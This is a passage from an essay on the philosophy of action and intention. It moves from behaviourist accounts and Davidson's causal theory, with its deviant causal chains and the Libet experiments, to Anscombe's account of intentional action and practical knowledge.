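The washing machine does seem to satisfy the law, since it heats the water because the water has to get hotter to reach the temperature on the dial. Taylor's reply to such cases was that a mechanical dog built to chase rabbits would not really be acting for a purpose, because we could explain its movements without mentioning one. But he accepted that the same would hold for us if scientists found a mechanistic explanation of everything we do, and he left it to experiment to decide whether such an explanation exists. That makes our status as agents depend on what neuroscience finds. Most people would sooner give up Taylor's condition than conclude that nobody has ever acted for a purpose.

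### Stimulus and response as disguised mental terms

In his 1959 review of Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*, Noam Chomsky examined the terms behaviourists use to describe their data. Skinner had suggested that when someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky points out that the speaker could equally have said that the painting was hanging too low or clashed with the wallpaper. Skinner could answer that a different property controlled each remark, but we would learn which property was the stimulus only by hearing what the person said. Chomsky concludes that a stimulus of this kind is no longer part of the physical world outside the speaker. Calling it the stimulus is a roundabout way of saying what the speaker had noticed or was thinking about.

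Chomsky presents Skinner with a dilemma. If every light or sound that reaches a person counts as a stimulus, and every bit of behaviour as a response, nobody has shown that laws connect the two. If "stimulus" and "response" apply only where such laws hold, most of what people say and do is not a response to a stimulus.

McGinn reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that something is a stimulus only for an organism that can respond to it in a certain way, and he thinks psychologists exploit the everyday sense in which people find things stimulating. Hamlyn makes a related point about stimulus generalisation, in which an animal trained with one stimulus also responds to similar ones. He says that what matters is how the animal perceives its situation.

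This is a strong objection to Skinner's account of conversation, but a weak one to his experiments. An experimenter can specify the wavelength of a light before the pigeon sees it and use a switch to record the pecks, so she does not have to guess what the bird noticed. Skinner did have to guess what a person looking at a painting noticed.

Chomsky's alternative does not reintroduce intentions either. He argued that people can learn and use language only because they have innate mechanisms, which his successors took to be computational. A mechanism that computes the grammar of a sentence is an inner cause of speech, but it is not an intention to say something. Someone could therefore accept Chomsky's account of language and still hope to keep intentions out of science.

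### A behaviourist who wants intentional language

Some behaviourists have come to think that they need the language of intentions. Foxall (2008), in *Intentional Behaviorism Revisited*, grants that radical behaviourism, Skinner's position, succeeds at predicting and influencing behaviour in the laboratory and in everyday economic life. But he argues that it relates behaviour to the environment without accounting for what a person does as a person, and that it does not explain why behaviour continues across different times and places. He also argues that it gives no way of deciding which of several interpretations to accept, since different causes can produce the same behaviour.

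Foxall says that when behaviourists meet these gaps, they either slip into talking about beliefs and desires or assume there is a learning history that would explain their data. He agrees that such a history always exists. But outside the laboratory it is usually unobtainable, as it would be for the watchman, and an explanation that depends on a history nobody can consult isn't much use.

He illustrates the difference in language with Alfred Mele's example of Oedipus, who meant to marry Jocasta but did not know she was his mother. In a sentence about Jocasta's height, we can replace "Jocasta" with "Oedipus's mother" and the sentence will still be true, but the same replacement makes "Oedipus intentionally married Jocasta" false. Foxall calls language that always allows such replacements "extensional", and says radical behaviourists are committed to using only this language. A behaviourist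 could choose between descriptions of what the man at the light switch did by looking at which consequences had followed in the past. But Oedipus had never before married Jocasta or married his mother, so his history does not favour one description over the other.

Other behaviourists disagreed. William Baum denied that statements about intentions are any more opaque than other statements. Marc Branch replied that a behaviourist should look at what people do after hearing a sentence, not at the sentence's form. Foxall answers that he is asking whether scientists can explain behaviour without talking about intentions themselves, not why people talk that way.

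Part of this disagreement is about the word "explain". Foxall concedes that a behaviourist who has found the conditions for predicting and controlling some behaviour has explained it by behaviourism's own standard. Such a behaviourist can ignore the complaint that the account leaves out the person, but the complaint about missing histories is harder to ignore, because he can't meet that standard without the history.

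### Goals and information without intentions

The critics' list leaves out descriptions that mention goals and information but not intentions. Bennett arrived at this kind of description by correcting Taylor's law. Animals do not always do what will bring them food. If an experimenter decided to feed an animal only when it lay down and stood up three times, the animal would go hungry because it had no information about the arrangement. So the law should say that an animal does what will bring it food if it has the information that doing so will bring food. Bennett says that an animal with this information "registers" the fact. He treats belief as one kind of registration and intention as one kind of goal, and he thinks the exact boundaries matter less than the structure.

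He also offers a rule for deciding when we may explain behaviour by a goal. Suppose an animal seems to have the goal of escaping leopards. If it makes the same muscle movements whenever it meets a particular smell, which a chemist could identify, we should explain the movements by the smell instead of the goal, because the simpler law covers the same cases. To test this, we give the animal other evidence of leopards, such as a sound, and make escape require a different movement. If it still gets away, perhaps after some trials to learn what works, then its responses have only one thing in common, which is that they are ways of escaping leopards. In that case we may explain them by the goal, even if each response also has a mechanistic explanation. This removes the threat that Taylor saw in neuroscience.

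With this vocabulary a behaviourist can handle most of the troublesome cases without using the word "intend". The rat that slipped had registered that pressing brings food, but this did not cause it to land on the lever. The watchman is checking the lock if, had he found the door open, he would have reported it and left the coat where it was. Oedipus would have called off the wedding if someone had convinced him that Jocasta was his mother, but hearing her name again would have changed nothing.

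Critics may say that the agent's own perspective is still missing. Lacey (1995), in *Teleological Behaviorism And The Intentional Scheme*, argues that Howard Rachlin's "teleological behaviourism" fails for this reason, even though it accepts that we need mental terms to account for human behaviour. Taylor put that perspective into his law with the phrase "in the view of the agent". Bennett's concept of registration partly captures it too, since an animal acts on the information it has and not on everything that is true.

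The locked door is the hardest case for Bennett. He speaks of an animal registering a fact, but it is not a fact that pushing will open this door. The man must be in a state that can lead him to push even though the door is locked. Bennett already has to allow for such states, because he counts belief as a kind of registration and beliefs can be false. A critic can reasonably say that a theory with goals and states that can be wrong about how to reach them has brought back desire and belief under other names. A behaviourist can reply that a washing machine with a faulty thermostat also has a goal and a wrong reading, but nobody thinks it has intentions.

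The critics have shown that nobody can pick out actions by describing movements, but they have no equally good argument against describing behaviour in terms of goals and information. To make one, they would have to say what an intention is beyond a state that represents a goal and causes the behaviour that should achieve it.

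## Actions as events caused by the agent's reasons

Donald Davidson took a reason to be something close to a state that represents a goal and causes the behaviour that should achieve it. When the night watchman pushes an office door, two histories of reward fit his push equally well, but on Davidson's theory we should ask which of the watchman's present states moved his arm. If he pushed because he wanted his coat and believed it was behind the door, he was trying to get in. If he pushed because he wanted to do his round properly and believed that pushing tests a lock, he was checking the lock.

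### The primary reason

Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, which opens with *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), calls such a pair a primary reason. It consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and a belief that this particular action is of that kind. A pro attitude is any favourable attitude, including wants, urges, moral convictions and a sense of duty. The agent need not think the action worth doing. For example, a man may have wanted all his life to drink a can of paint, and finally drink one, without ever believing it was a good idea.

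A reason explains an action only under some descriptions, as in the example of the man at the light switch. His desire for light and his belief about the switch "rationalise", in Davidson's term, his flipping the switch but not his alerting the prowler. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, notes that this requirement limits the belief, which has to concern the action as described, but hardly limits the pro attitude. People flip switches because they want to light a room, waste electricity or stretch an arm.

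A person can have a primary reason for doing something, and it can happen, without her doing it for that reason. For example, a cook might want a tastier stew and believe that sage would improve it, but the sage falls in because someone bumps her hand. Davidson therefore adds that a primary reason causes the action it explains.

Adding the criterion from *Agency*, that an action must be intentional under some description, gives the causal theory in its usual form. An event *e* is an action of an agent S if and only if there is a description *d* of *e*, and a property F, such that

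1. S has a pro attitude towards actions with F,
2. S believes that *e*, as *d* describes it, has F, and
3. this attitude and this belief cause *e* in the right way.

Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, stresses that Davidson's 1963 paper gives only necessary conditions for acting intentionally. The words "in the right way" stand in for whatever would make those conditions sufficient.

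In *Agency*, Davidson also argues that *e* is always a bodily movement, if we use the term broadly. A queen kills a king by moving her hand so that poison runs into his ear. If killing him were a further action, there would be something left for her to do once she had moved her hand, and there isn't. So, for Davidson, all that people ever do is move their bodies, and the consequences follow without any further action. He applies this even to tying shoelaces, although few people could describe the finger movements or make them without laces. He answers that they can describe them as the movements needed to tie the laces, which is not very informative but is true, and that is enough for his argument. If actions are bodily movements, the events he explains by reasons are also events that a physiologist can explain by nerves and muscles.

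### Whether a reason can be a cause

According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers in 1963 were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. They thought that if Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude, his decision explained the kneeling but did not cause it.

In *Free Action* (1961), A. I. Melden argued that an intention cannot cause the action intended, because the two are logically connected. Nobody counts as intentionally signalling a turn, for example, unless he intends to signal. In *The Logical Connection Argument*, Cam (1978) identifies David Hume's requirement that a cause and its effect be distinct as a basic assumption of Melden's argument.

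Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions, whereas causal connections hold between events. The word "sunburn" describes an effect by its cause, but the cause and the effect are still distinct. Any true causal claim can be made trivial by describing the cause in terms of its effect. If A caused B, we can call A "the cause of B" and say that the cause of B caused B, but A still caused B.

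A defender of Melden could say that wanting to do something is just a disposition to do it, so "he did it because he wanted to" is about as informative as "it dissolved because it was soluble". Davidson answers that a want, unlike solubility, which has a single test, can be tested in many ways, because it shows in feelings and in actions other than the one it explains. For example, a man who wants to turn on the light may grumble about the dark and ask where the switch is.

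Another objection was that causes require laws, and there is no law that people who want something and know how to get it will act accordingly. Davidson agrees that there is no such law, but replies that someone can see a rock break a window, and be certain that the rock broke it, without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. He thinks some law must cover the case, but it may describe the events in quite different terms. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another, nobody looks for a law connecting events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13. Similarly, the laws that cover actions may belong to neurology or chemistry.

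This reply allows reasons to be causes, but it has worried Davidson's critics, including Jaegwon Kim. If the law that covers a man's arm-raising is about neurons, it is hard to see how it matters that the neural state was a want for light rather than for something else. Davidson can say that the want caused the movement, since the want is the neural state. He has more trouble saying that it caused the movement because it was a want for light, which is the kind of claim we usually make when we give someone's reason.

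Timing is also a difficulty, because wants and beliefs can last for years and so do not by themselves explain why someone raises an arm at a particular moment. Davidson says that the driver who signals noticed his turn coming up, and that this noticing triggered the action. He admits that we sometimes cannot explain why we acted when we did. Similarly, engineers may know that a structural defect caused a bridge to collapse without knowing what triggered the collapse.

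### Two reasons and one action

Davidson's positive argument concerns people who have more than one reason for what they do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believes he can get either at Gus the Barber's. Suppose he goes there for the haircut. Both pairs of want and belief make the trip reasonable, so we cannot identify his reason for going by asking which pair makes it reasonable. According to the causal theory, his reason was the pair involving the haircut, because only that pair caused the trip.

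"Davidson's challenge" is to explain which of an agent's reasons he acted on, as well as a causal account does but without mentioning causes. Some philosophers have tried to meet it by asking whether the agent would have acted without each reason, while followers of Anscombe have appealed to what an agent knows of his own action.

In one of Davidson's cases, a man who is poisoning Charles wants both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way. The man may sincerely say that he is acting out of mercy and be wrong. So which motive moved him depends on something other than what he would say, and a causal difference between the two motives is the obvious candidate. Davidson acknowledged that this argument relies on a lack of alternatives, so a plausible non-causal account of the difference would weaken it.

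### The climber who lets go

Most of the literature on the theory concerns the words "in the right way". Davidson himself supplied the best-known problem case in 1973. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The want and the knowledge unnerve him so much that his hands loosen and the other man falls. A primary reason for letting go caused the loosening, but by a deviant causal chain. He did not let go intentionally, and it's doubtful that he did anything at all.

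Deviance can also occur after the agent has acted. In Daniel Bennett's example, a man shoots at his enemy and misses by a wide margin, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man certainly fired the gun, and the only doubt is whether he killed his enemy intentionally. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser require that the result come about roughly as the agent planned, and the man had not planned a stampede. The climber was not carrying out a plan, so his case needs a different solution.

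Mele proposed in 1992 that the agent's intention must be the proximate cause of what he does, with nothing else in between. This excludes the climber, who never formed an intention to let go. It also seems to exclude a climber who does form one and is so horrified by it that his hands shake and the rope slips, since the horror comes between the intention and the shaking. But something always comes between an intention and a movement, if only the signals in nerves and muscles. Mele can answer that the action starts in the brain, when the signal to the muscles is sent, and that the intention must directly cause that. But a climber whose intention directly set off a convulsion in his hands would meet this condition and still not have let go on purpose.

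Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith ask instead whether the movement is sensitive to changed conditions. A climber who lets go on purpose would open his hands differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, and he would do something else if he realised that a safety latch still fastened the rope to his hips. Shaking hands and convulsions do not adjust like this, so they fail the test.

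Requiring that the movement be sensitive to the agent's intention does not exclude a climber whose movements another person controls. A scientist might read the climber's intention from his brain and work his hands by remote control, adjusting for sticky ropes and latches. The movement would be as sensitive as the condition requires, but it seems to be the scientist's action. Bishop rules out causal chains that run through another agent's intentional actions. This gives the right verdict, but it will disappoint anyone hoping to define action without presupposing it.

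In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that these repairs are misdirected, because what makes a movement an action is the agent's guidance while it is happening, not what happened beforehand. Guidance does not require constant effort. A driver whose car is coasting downhill may be satisfied with its speed and direction and do nothing to change them, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to intervene. The unnerved climber is not guiding his hands, since they would have opened even if he had tried to keep them shut.

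But whether a guided movement is an action depends on what guides it. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen and a mechanism in the body keeps them at the right width, and Frankfurt agrees that the person does not do this. He therefore has to separate movements that the person guides from movements that only a mechanism inside the person guides, which is very close to the distinction between action and mere event that he set out to explain. Guidance does not meet Davidson's challenge either, because the driver guides the car equally well whether he is coasting to save petrol or because he enjoys it.

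Frankfurt also complained that, on causal theories, actions and mere happenings "do not differ essentially in themselves at all" (quoted in *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action*). Causal theories do have this consequence, but it isn't obviously a fault. A banknote and a perfect forgery need not differ in themselves either, but the difference in their origins is real and matters in law.

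A causal theorist can also appeal to guidance. Kieran Setiya suggests that when someone acts intentionally, his desire starts the movement and keeps guiding it towards what he wants. Di Nucci objects that the climber's case troubles us because the climber lacks control, and that control does not depend on having the right mental states as causes. But he concedes that our intuitions about control do not by themselves refute the causal theory, since there may be a causal account of control.

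Davidson despaired of saying what the right way is. He thought a complete answer would amount to a law stating when people with given beliefs and desires will act, and he had independent arguments that no such strict law exists. Ferrero, in *Intention*, reads him as thinking his view could survive without an answer. It probably can, as a theory of how reasons explain actions. But the critics of behaviourism demanded a way to tell actions from mere events, and a theory that leaves "the right way" unexplained doesn't fully supply one.

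### Why intention became a state of its own

Davidson's 1963 theory mentions beliefs and pro attitudes but not intentions. At the time, he held that "the intention with which James went to church" does not name anything in James. The phrase only describes his going more fully, by indicating the kind of reason that caused it, such as a wish to please his mother. Had this view held up, we could have explained behaviour without ascribing intentions, though only by ascribing wants and beliefs instead.

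Davidson at first held that the word "intention" only redescribes an action, but he gave up this view in a 1978 paper. Someone can intend to build a squirrel house and never start. There is then no action for the word to redescribe, so the intention must be a state he is in. It would be odd if that state disappeared as soon as he started work. After writing the first letter of the word "action", a person has much the same attitude to writing the rest as he had before. Davidson came to identify an intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable.

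Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that this leaves out what intentions are for. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with one holiday a year thinks that Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach would be equally good, so judging which is more desirable won't get her to either place. Once she intends to go to Daytona Beach, her intention settles what she will do, and she can stop deliberating and make other plans around it, such as finding a hotel there. The intention has to resist reconsideration, since there's no point in booking a room if she expects to change her mind tomorrow. A desire doesn't settle what she will do in this way, since she can go on wanting both holidays even though she can't sensibly intend to take both.

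In most later versions of the theory, wants and beliefs cause an intention, which causes the movement. Adding the intention also matters for prediction, because an observer who knew the woman's intention could say which town's hotels she would telephone, while even complete knowledge of her desires would not be enough.

### The agent who disappears

David Velleman objected in 1992 that on this standard story nobody does anything. Reasons cause an intention, and the intention causes a movement, but the person seems to be only the place where these events occur. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* calls this objection "the Problem of Disappearing Agents". In Velleman's example, a man meets an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him to sharper and sharper replies, and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had hardened in the weeks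 before into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his replies sharp. His desires caused an intention, and the intention caused what he said, but he may feel that his resentment was speaking rather than him.

Melden had earlier said that a causal account of action makes the agent "a helpless victim" of what occurs in him. Davidson answered that a cause need not be produced by another agent. Some of the causes of a man's movement are his own wants and beliefs, and when they cause it in the right way, he is acting and needs to do nothing further.

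Velleman's man shows that this answer is not quite enough, since his own desires caused what he did and he still felt like a bystander. One response is to say that the agent himself, and not any event in him, causes the action, as Roderick Chisholm did in 1964. Davidson raised a dilemma for this view. Suppose the agent's causing the movement is a separate event. If that event is an action, we still have an action to explain, and if it is not, we are explaining what he does by something he does not do. If it is not a separate event, "he caused it" means no more than "he did it".

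Velleman did not want agents as extra causes either, so he assigned the agent's role to a motive, the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which adds its force to whichever other motive the person has most reason to follow. That desire was not at work in the quarrel. Velleman's view seems a good account of what was missing, but the man still acted. He chose wounding words and said them on purpose, and he could hardly tell his friend that he had not said them. So Velleman has probably described a better kind of action without showing that the causal theory is wrong about ordinary actions.

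### Actions that seem to lack a reason

In 1991 Rosalind Hursthouse described a group of actions she called arational. In one example, Jane, in a wave of hatred, tears at a photograph of Joan with her nails and gouges out the eyes. In another, a widower rolls in his dead wife's clothes. These people act intentionally, but they are not trying to achieve anything. Jane does not believe that she is hurting Joan, so she seems to lack the belief needed to complete a primary reason.

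Michael Smith replied that Jane wants to gouge out the eyes in the photograph and believes that she can do so by moving her fingers as she does. This matches Davidson's claim that acting for no reason is acting for no further reason. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum (2023) point out in *Notes to Action* that the claim mattered to Davidson because it let him say that a primary reason explains the action even in such cases, and so still define intentional action as action for a reason. Smith's reply preserves this definition, but the explanation it gives is rather thin. "She wanted to" explains less about why Jane attacked the photograph than "she hated Joan" does, and hatred is neither the desire nor the belief that makes up a primary reason.

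Brian O'Shaughnessy's cases, from *The Will* (1980), are harder. A man reading a book moves his tongue idly around his mouth without noticing. He can stop as soon as he notices, which he couldn't do with a hiccup. But he had no reason for the movement and no intention to make it, and there seems to be no description under which he did it intentionally. O'Shaughnessy called such acts sub-intentional.

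A causal theorist could insist that the man had a faint desire to move his tongue, but there is little evidence for that desire apart from the movement. The theorist could also deny that the movement was an action and class it with hiccups. A better response would be to admit that Davidson's criterion doesn't cover everything people do, and to keep the theory for what they do intentionally. Frankfurt's theory may cover the tongue movement, if the man is guiding it without noticing, much as it covers the spider's movements.

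### Libet's clock

The causal theory also requires that an intention come before the movement and help to produce it, a claim neuroscientists might test. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues published an experiment that many people took as evidence against this claim. Participants flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. After each movement they said where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movement, and electrodes on the arm recorded when the muscle became active.

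When participants had not planned when to move, the brain activity known as the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle activity. Their reported awareness of wanting to move came about 350 milliseconds later, only about 200 milliseconds before the muscle activity. Libet concluded that the brain begins a voluntary movement unconsciously, although he thought people still had time to consciously veto it.

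These timings don't show that intentions play no part in causing actions. The reported awareness still came before the movement, and an intention that has earlier causes in the brain can itself be a cause. Davidson never required people to be aware of a want when it starts to work. The participants had also formed an intention much earlier, when they agreed to flex their wrists at some point. To refute the causal theory, Libet would have needed evidence beyond the order of events that the early brain activity produced the movement and the intention by separate routes, so that the movement would have happened without the intention.

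A single readiness potential is hard to see, so researchers align dozens of recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity before it. Another problem is that this method leaves out any occasion when activity built up but no movement followed.

Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene showed in 2012 that the averaging could produce the slow build-up. In their model, the level of activity *x* changes over each short interval Δ*t* by (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* plus random noise. *I* is a weak, constant push that comes from the instruction to move at some point, and *k* sets how quickly activity leaks away. The person moves shortly after *x* crosses a threshold. Since *I* alone is too weak to bring *x* to the threshold, movements tend to follow chance upswings in the noise. Averaging the activity before many crossings turns these upswings into a smooth ramp, even though nothing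 at the start of the ramp determined that a movement would follow.

They tested this by telling participants to move as soon as they heard a click, which sometimes interrupted them as they waited. If activity constantly drifts up and down, some clicks should come when a participant is already close to the threshold, and those responses should be fast. The fastest responses did follow a drift in the expected direction that had begun before the click. This drift could not have been preparation for responding to the click, because participants could not predict it.

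If the model is right, the brain decides to move less than half a second in advance, much nearer to the time when people report wanting to move. But in the model, noise largely determines the moment, so the model does not show that a conscious intention does. Davidson can accept this, because he already allowed that we cannot always explain why we acted when we did. The participant's reason still explains why he flexed his wrist during the experiment, even if noise explains the timing.

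Libet's findings about wrist flexing may also not apply to choices people care about. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between two charities. In some trials the choice could decide which charity received $1,000, and in others both stood to receive $500 whatever the participant chose. A readiness potential preceded the choices that made no difference, but it was absent or much weaker before those that mattered. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that Libet's signal may be typical of arbitrary choices, for which people have no reason to prefer one option or moment to another.

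According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the radical conclusions drawn from Libet's work are now widely thought to rest on faulty conceptual and empirical grounds. That removes an objection to the claim that intentions cause movements, but it is not evidence for it. For evidence, we need studies that change people's intentions and test whether their behaviour changes.

Mele cites studies of this kind, including one from 1997 in which Sheina Orbell and colleagues asked some women to write down when and where they would examine their breasts for lumps during the next month. Among the women who already strongly intended to examine themselves, all of those who wrote down a time and place did the examination, compared with about half of those who wrote nothing down. Forming a more definite intention seems to have made the difference. A behaviourist could reply that the women were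 following an instruction they had written for themselves, but would then have to explain, without mentioning what the women meant to do, what connected the note to the movement weeks later.

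## Anscombe's account: action and the agent's own knowledge of it

A causal theorist finds out whether the night watchman is checking the lock or trying to get in by looking for the want and belief that moved his arm. Most people would ask him why he is pushing the door, and G. E. M. Anscombe, a friend and colleague of Wittgenstein, built a theory of action on that question. In *Intention* (1957), published six years before Davidson's first paper on the subject, she defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies.

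Anscombe wants the sense of "Why?" in which the answer gives a reason for acting. She admits that this is circular, since nobody could pick out that sense without already knowing what a reason for acting is. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, an online teaching essay, reprints her example of someone who knocks a cup off a table because he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. His answer gives a cause rather than a reason. An answer can mention an earlier event and still give a reason, as when a killer says "He killed my father."

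Anscombe therefore considers, for each answer people can give, whether someone who gives it accepts or rejects the question. Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’*, sees a parallel with Wittgenstein's later investigations of everyday psychological concepts.

### Answers that turn the question away

One such answer is "I was not aware I was doing that". The speaker may be lying, and sometimes the answer is hardly intelligible. If a man with a saw in his hand said he was not aware that he was sawing a plank, we might wonder whether he knew the word "plank". But he could easily be unaware that the plank is oak, or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing Smith's plank is the same action as sawing the plank, so his answer rejects only one description of what he is doing. Davidson followed Anscombe in holding that actions are intentional only under a description.

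Saying that a movement was involuntary also rejects the question, but Anscombe can't rely on the word "involuntary", because it contains the distinction she is trying to explain. She relies instead on the idea of knowing something without observation. People usually know where their arms and legs are without looking. They know in the same way that a leg jerked as they were falling asleep, but not what made it jerk. This lets her define one class of involuntary movements without using the word "voluntary". They are movements that a person knows about without observation but whose causes he could learn only by observation.

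The man who knocked over the cup is harder to classify, since he knows without observation that the face made him jump. Anscombe calls this "mental causality", and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gasp at the hissing of a snake. She thinks revenge is different because it involves ideas of good and harm. The avenger sees himself as returning a harm, while the man who saw the face at the window was merely startled. She doesn't claim the line is always sharp. Someone who says "I put it down because he told me to" might have made a considered decision to obey, or might have done something close to flinching.

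For Anscombe, someone who answers "for no particular reason" has still accepted the question "Why?", just as someone who answers "none" has accepted the question of how much money is in his pockets. So the person who drums his fingers because he feels like it acts intentionally, and O'Shaughnessy's reader, who moves his tongue without noticing, does not. The reader was a problem for Davidson, who wanted a criterion for everything people do, but not for Anscombe, who is defining only intentional action. She also thinks "for no particular reason" does not always make sense. We would not understand someone who gave that answer after carefully spreading all his green books over the roof. And if nobody ever gave any other answer, her question "Why?" would not exist, and neither would intentional action.

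### The man at the pump

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects can't be noticed until it is too late to cure them. Party chiefs live in the house with their families. The chiefs control a great state, are exterminating the Jews, and may be planning a world war. The man who contaminated the source has calculated that good men will come to power if the chiefs die, and he has explained all this to the man at the pump.

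Anscombe asks what the man at the pump is doing. We can put "Why?" to him under one description after another:

- A. He is moving his arm up and down. Why? To operate the pump.
- B. He is operating the pump. Why? To replenish the water supply.
- C. He is replenishing the water supply. Why? To poison the inhabitants.
- D. He is poisoning the inhabitants. Why? To get better men into power.

At each step from A to C, the answer to "Why?" is the next description. In these circumstances, moving his arm is how he operates the pump, operating the pump is how he replenishes the supply, and replenishing the supply is how he poisons the household. So the list gives four descriptions of one action, ordered from means to end. D is also the intention with which he does everything above it, and if someone asked him at A why he was moving his arm, he could answer with D directly.

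Other true descriptions don't belong in this order. Muscles with Latin names are contracting in his arm, and his nerves are producing certain substances. His arm casts a shadow on a rockery, which from one position looks like a face. The pump is clicking out a rhythm. If we asked why he was contracting one of those muscles, he would say he wasn't aware of it. He may hear the clicking, but unless he is keeping up the rhythm for some purpose, it is only a noise the pump makes.

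In Anscombe's next version of the story, the man knows that the water is poisonous but says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job." He has given no reason for poisoning anyone, so he is not poisoning them intentionally, though most people would judge him almost as harshly. A murderer cannot excuse himself just by saying this, because what a man says about his intentions has to fit what he knows and does. Someone who knows that his camera is in the cellar cannot be going upstairs to fetch it. If the man at the pump carried on after his employer had told him to go home, we would stop believing that he was only doing his job.

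The questions can continue past D. In *The Intention of Intention*, Millgram (2026) places the limit of the action where the agent no longer sees how one thing will bring about the next. The man can see how killing the chiefs will change the regime, so on Millgram's reading he is also changing the regime. He only hopes that a good life for everybody will follow, so the good life lies outside the action. Eventually, he has to say what is desirable about the thing he wants, for example that it is pleasant or just, and after that it makes no sense to ask "What for?" again.

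Read from the bottom up, the list is what Aristotle called practical reasoning, which starts from something a person wants and ends with something he can do now. Anscombe is describing an order in what the man does. He must understand this order, but he need not go through the steps in his head as he acts.

### An order instead of an ingredient

Anscombe concludes that when we call an action intentional, we do not mention any extra feature it had at the time. To prove this, she supposes that there is one. In Millgram's reconstruction, we would then have a movement that is not yet intentional, such as muscles contracting in an arm, and a separate item that makes it intentional under some descriptions and not others. But if the item is separate, nothing about the movement limits which descriptions the item picks out. A man chopping vegetables could be intentionally commuting to work or enlisting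 in the army. The man at the pump could clear himself by adding an inner intention merely to earn his wages.

Millgram admits that this argument doesn't persuade the people it is aimed at, and he thinks it probably shouldn't persuade them on its own. For Bratman, an intention is a state that directs the movement, so it can't have just any content. A state that directs someone's hands to chop carrots is not an intention to commute. The argument succeeds against the idea that an intention is an inner label, but it doesn't refute the causal theory.

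Anscombe's account is still a real alternative to the causal theory, which holds that an intention is an efficient cause of a movement, meaning that it brings the movement about. Anscombe treats the intention as the form of what the agent is doing. Aristotle would have called this a formal cause, meaning what makes something the thing it is. For example, "stop" and "pots" contain the same letters, and only the arrangement makes them different words. Wittgenstein asked what is left over once we subtract the arm's movement from the raising of it. On Anscombe's account, nothing is left over, because the intention is not an extra element added to the movement.

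If Anscombe is right, an observer who stopped ascribing intentions would lose most of his ordinary descriptions of what people do, as well as his explanations. She compares "the stove is burning" with "the man is paying his gas bill". The second description covers an enormous variety of movements, and we apply it only because we understand them in the order that the question "Why?" brings out. The same is true of building a house and writing on a blackboard. Bennett's vocabulary of goals and information could recover some of this order, since it also groups movements by what they are for, but it does not capture the fact that the man at the pump can say what he is doing.

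Anscombe also speaks of intention in animals, which cannot answer questions. We have to find their means and ends by watching them, as Tolman did with his rats, so the order of means and ends does not always depend on the agent being able to state it.

### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe says that people know their own intentional actions without observation. A teacher writing on a board can say with her eyes shut what she is writing, while her pupils have to look. Anscombe thinks the teacher knows, without observation, something that is happening in the classroom. An obvious objection is that the teacher knows only her intention without looking, and has to look to find out what has appeared on the board, because the chalk may have broken. Anscombe refuses to divide the teacher's knowledge into these two parts.

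One attempt to make this knowledge less mysterious appeals to the bodily sense by which people feel their limbs move. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe’s Intention §32ff*, discusses Hanna Pickard's version and objects that such feedback takes 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, whereas the teacher knew what she would write before she started. Newstead's better objection is that people know their actions under broad descriptions and are often ignorant of the narrow ones. The man at the pump might know from feeling his arm move that it is going up and down, but not that he is replenishing a water supply.

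Anscombe explains the difference between the two kinds of knowledge with a shopping list. A man goes round town buying what is on his list, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But if both say "butter" and the man's basket contains margarine, the detective has made a mistake in his list, and he corrects it by changing the word. It would be absurd for the shopper to do the same, because his list was fine and his mistake was in what he did.

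Anscombe argues that modern philosophers recognise only the detective's kind of knowledge, in which the facts come first and our beliefs have to match them. The shopper's list, by contrast, sets the standard for what he buys. She calls the knowledge that corresponds to the list practical, and borrows Thomas Aquinas's formula that it is "the cause of what it understands".

But a man with butter on his shopping list does not know that he has bought butter if he has bought margarine. Anscombe faces this problem when she imagines someone who directs a building project without seeing it. If the workers ignore his orders, it is unclear what he knows. Ozaltun argues that the director's knowledge is knowledge of what happens. On this view, the many readers who have taken Anscombe to mean that it is in some way independent of what happens are mistaken. Ozaltun seems right, since otherwise the director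 would know only what he had ordered. But then he can lose his knowledge because of what the workers do, without any change in him. Anscombe allows for such failures. According to Newstead, she thinks they must be rare, because if people regularly failed to do what they took themselves to be doing, we could not identify their intentions.

Her interpreters also disagree about the word "cause". *Anscombe on Practical Knowledge* (2016) argues that practical knowledge is a formal cause only when its object is the carrying out of an intention, and that people can also have practical knowledge of the future and the past. The chapter *Practical Knowledge* argues that she meant practical knowledge to be an efficient cause too. On this reading, the man's knowledge makes his pumping an intentional poisoning and also helps to produce it. That would bring her closer to Davidson, though in his theory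 a want and a belief produce the action, rather than the agent's knowledge of what he is doing.

### Ten carbon copies

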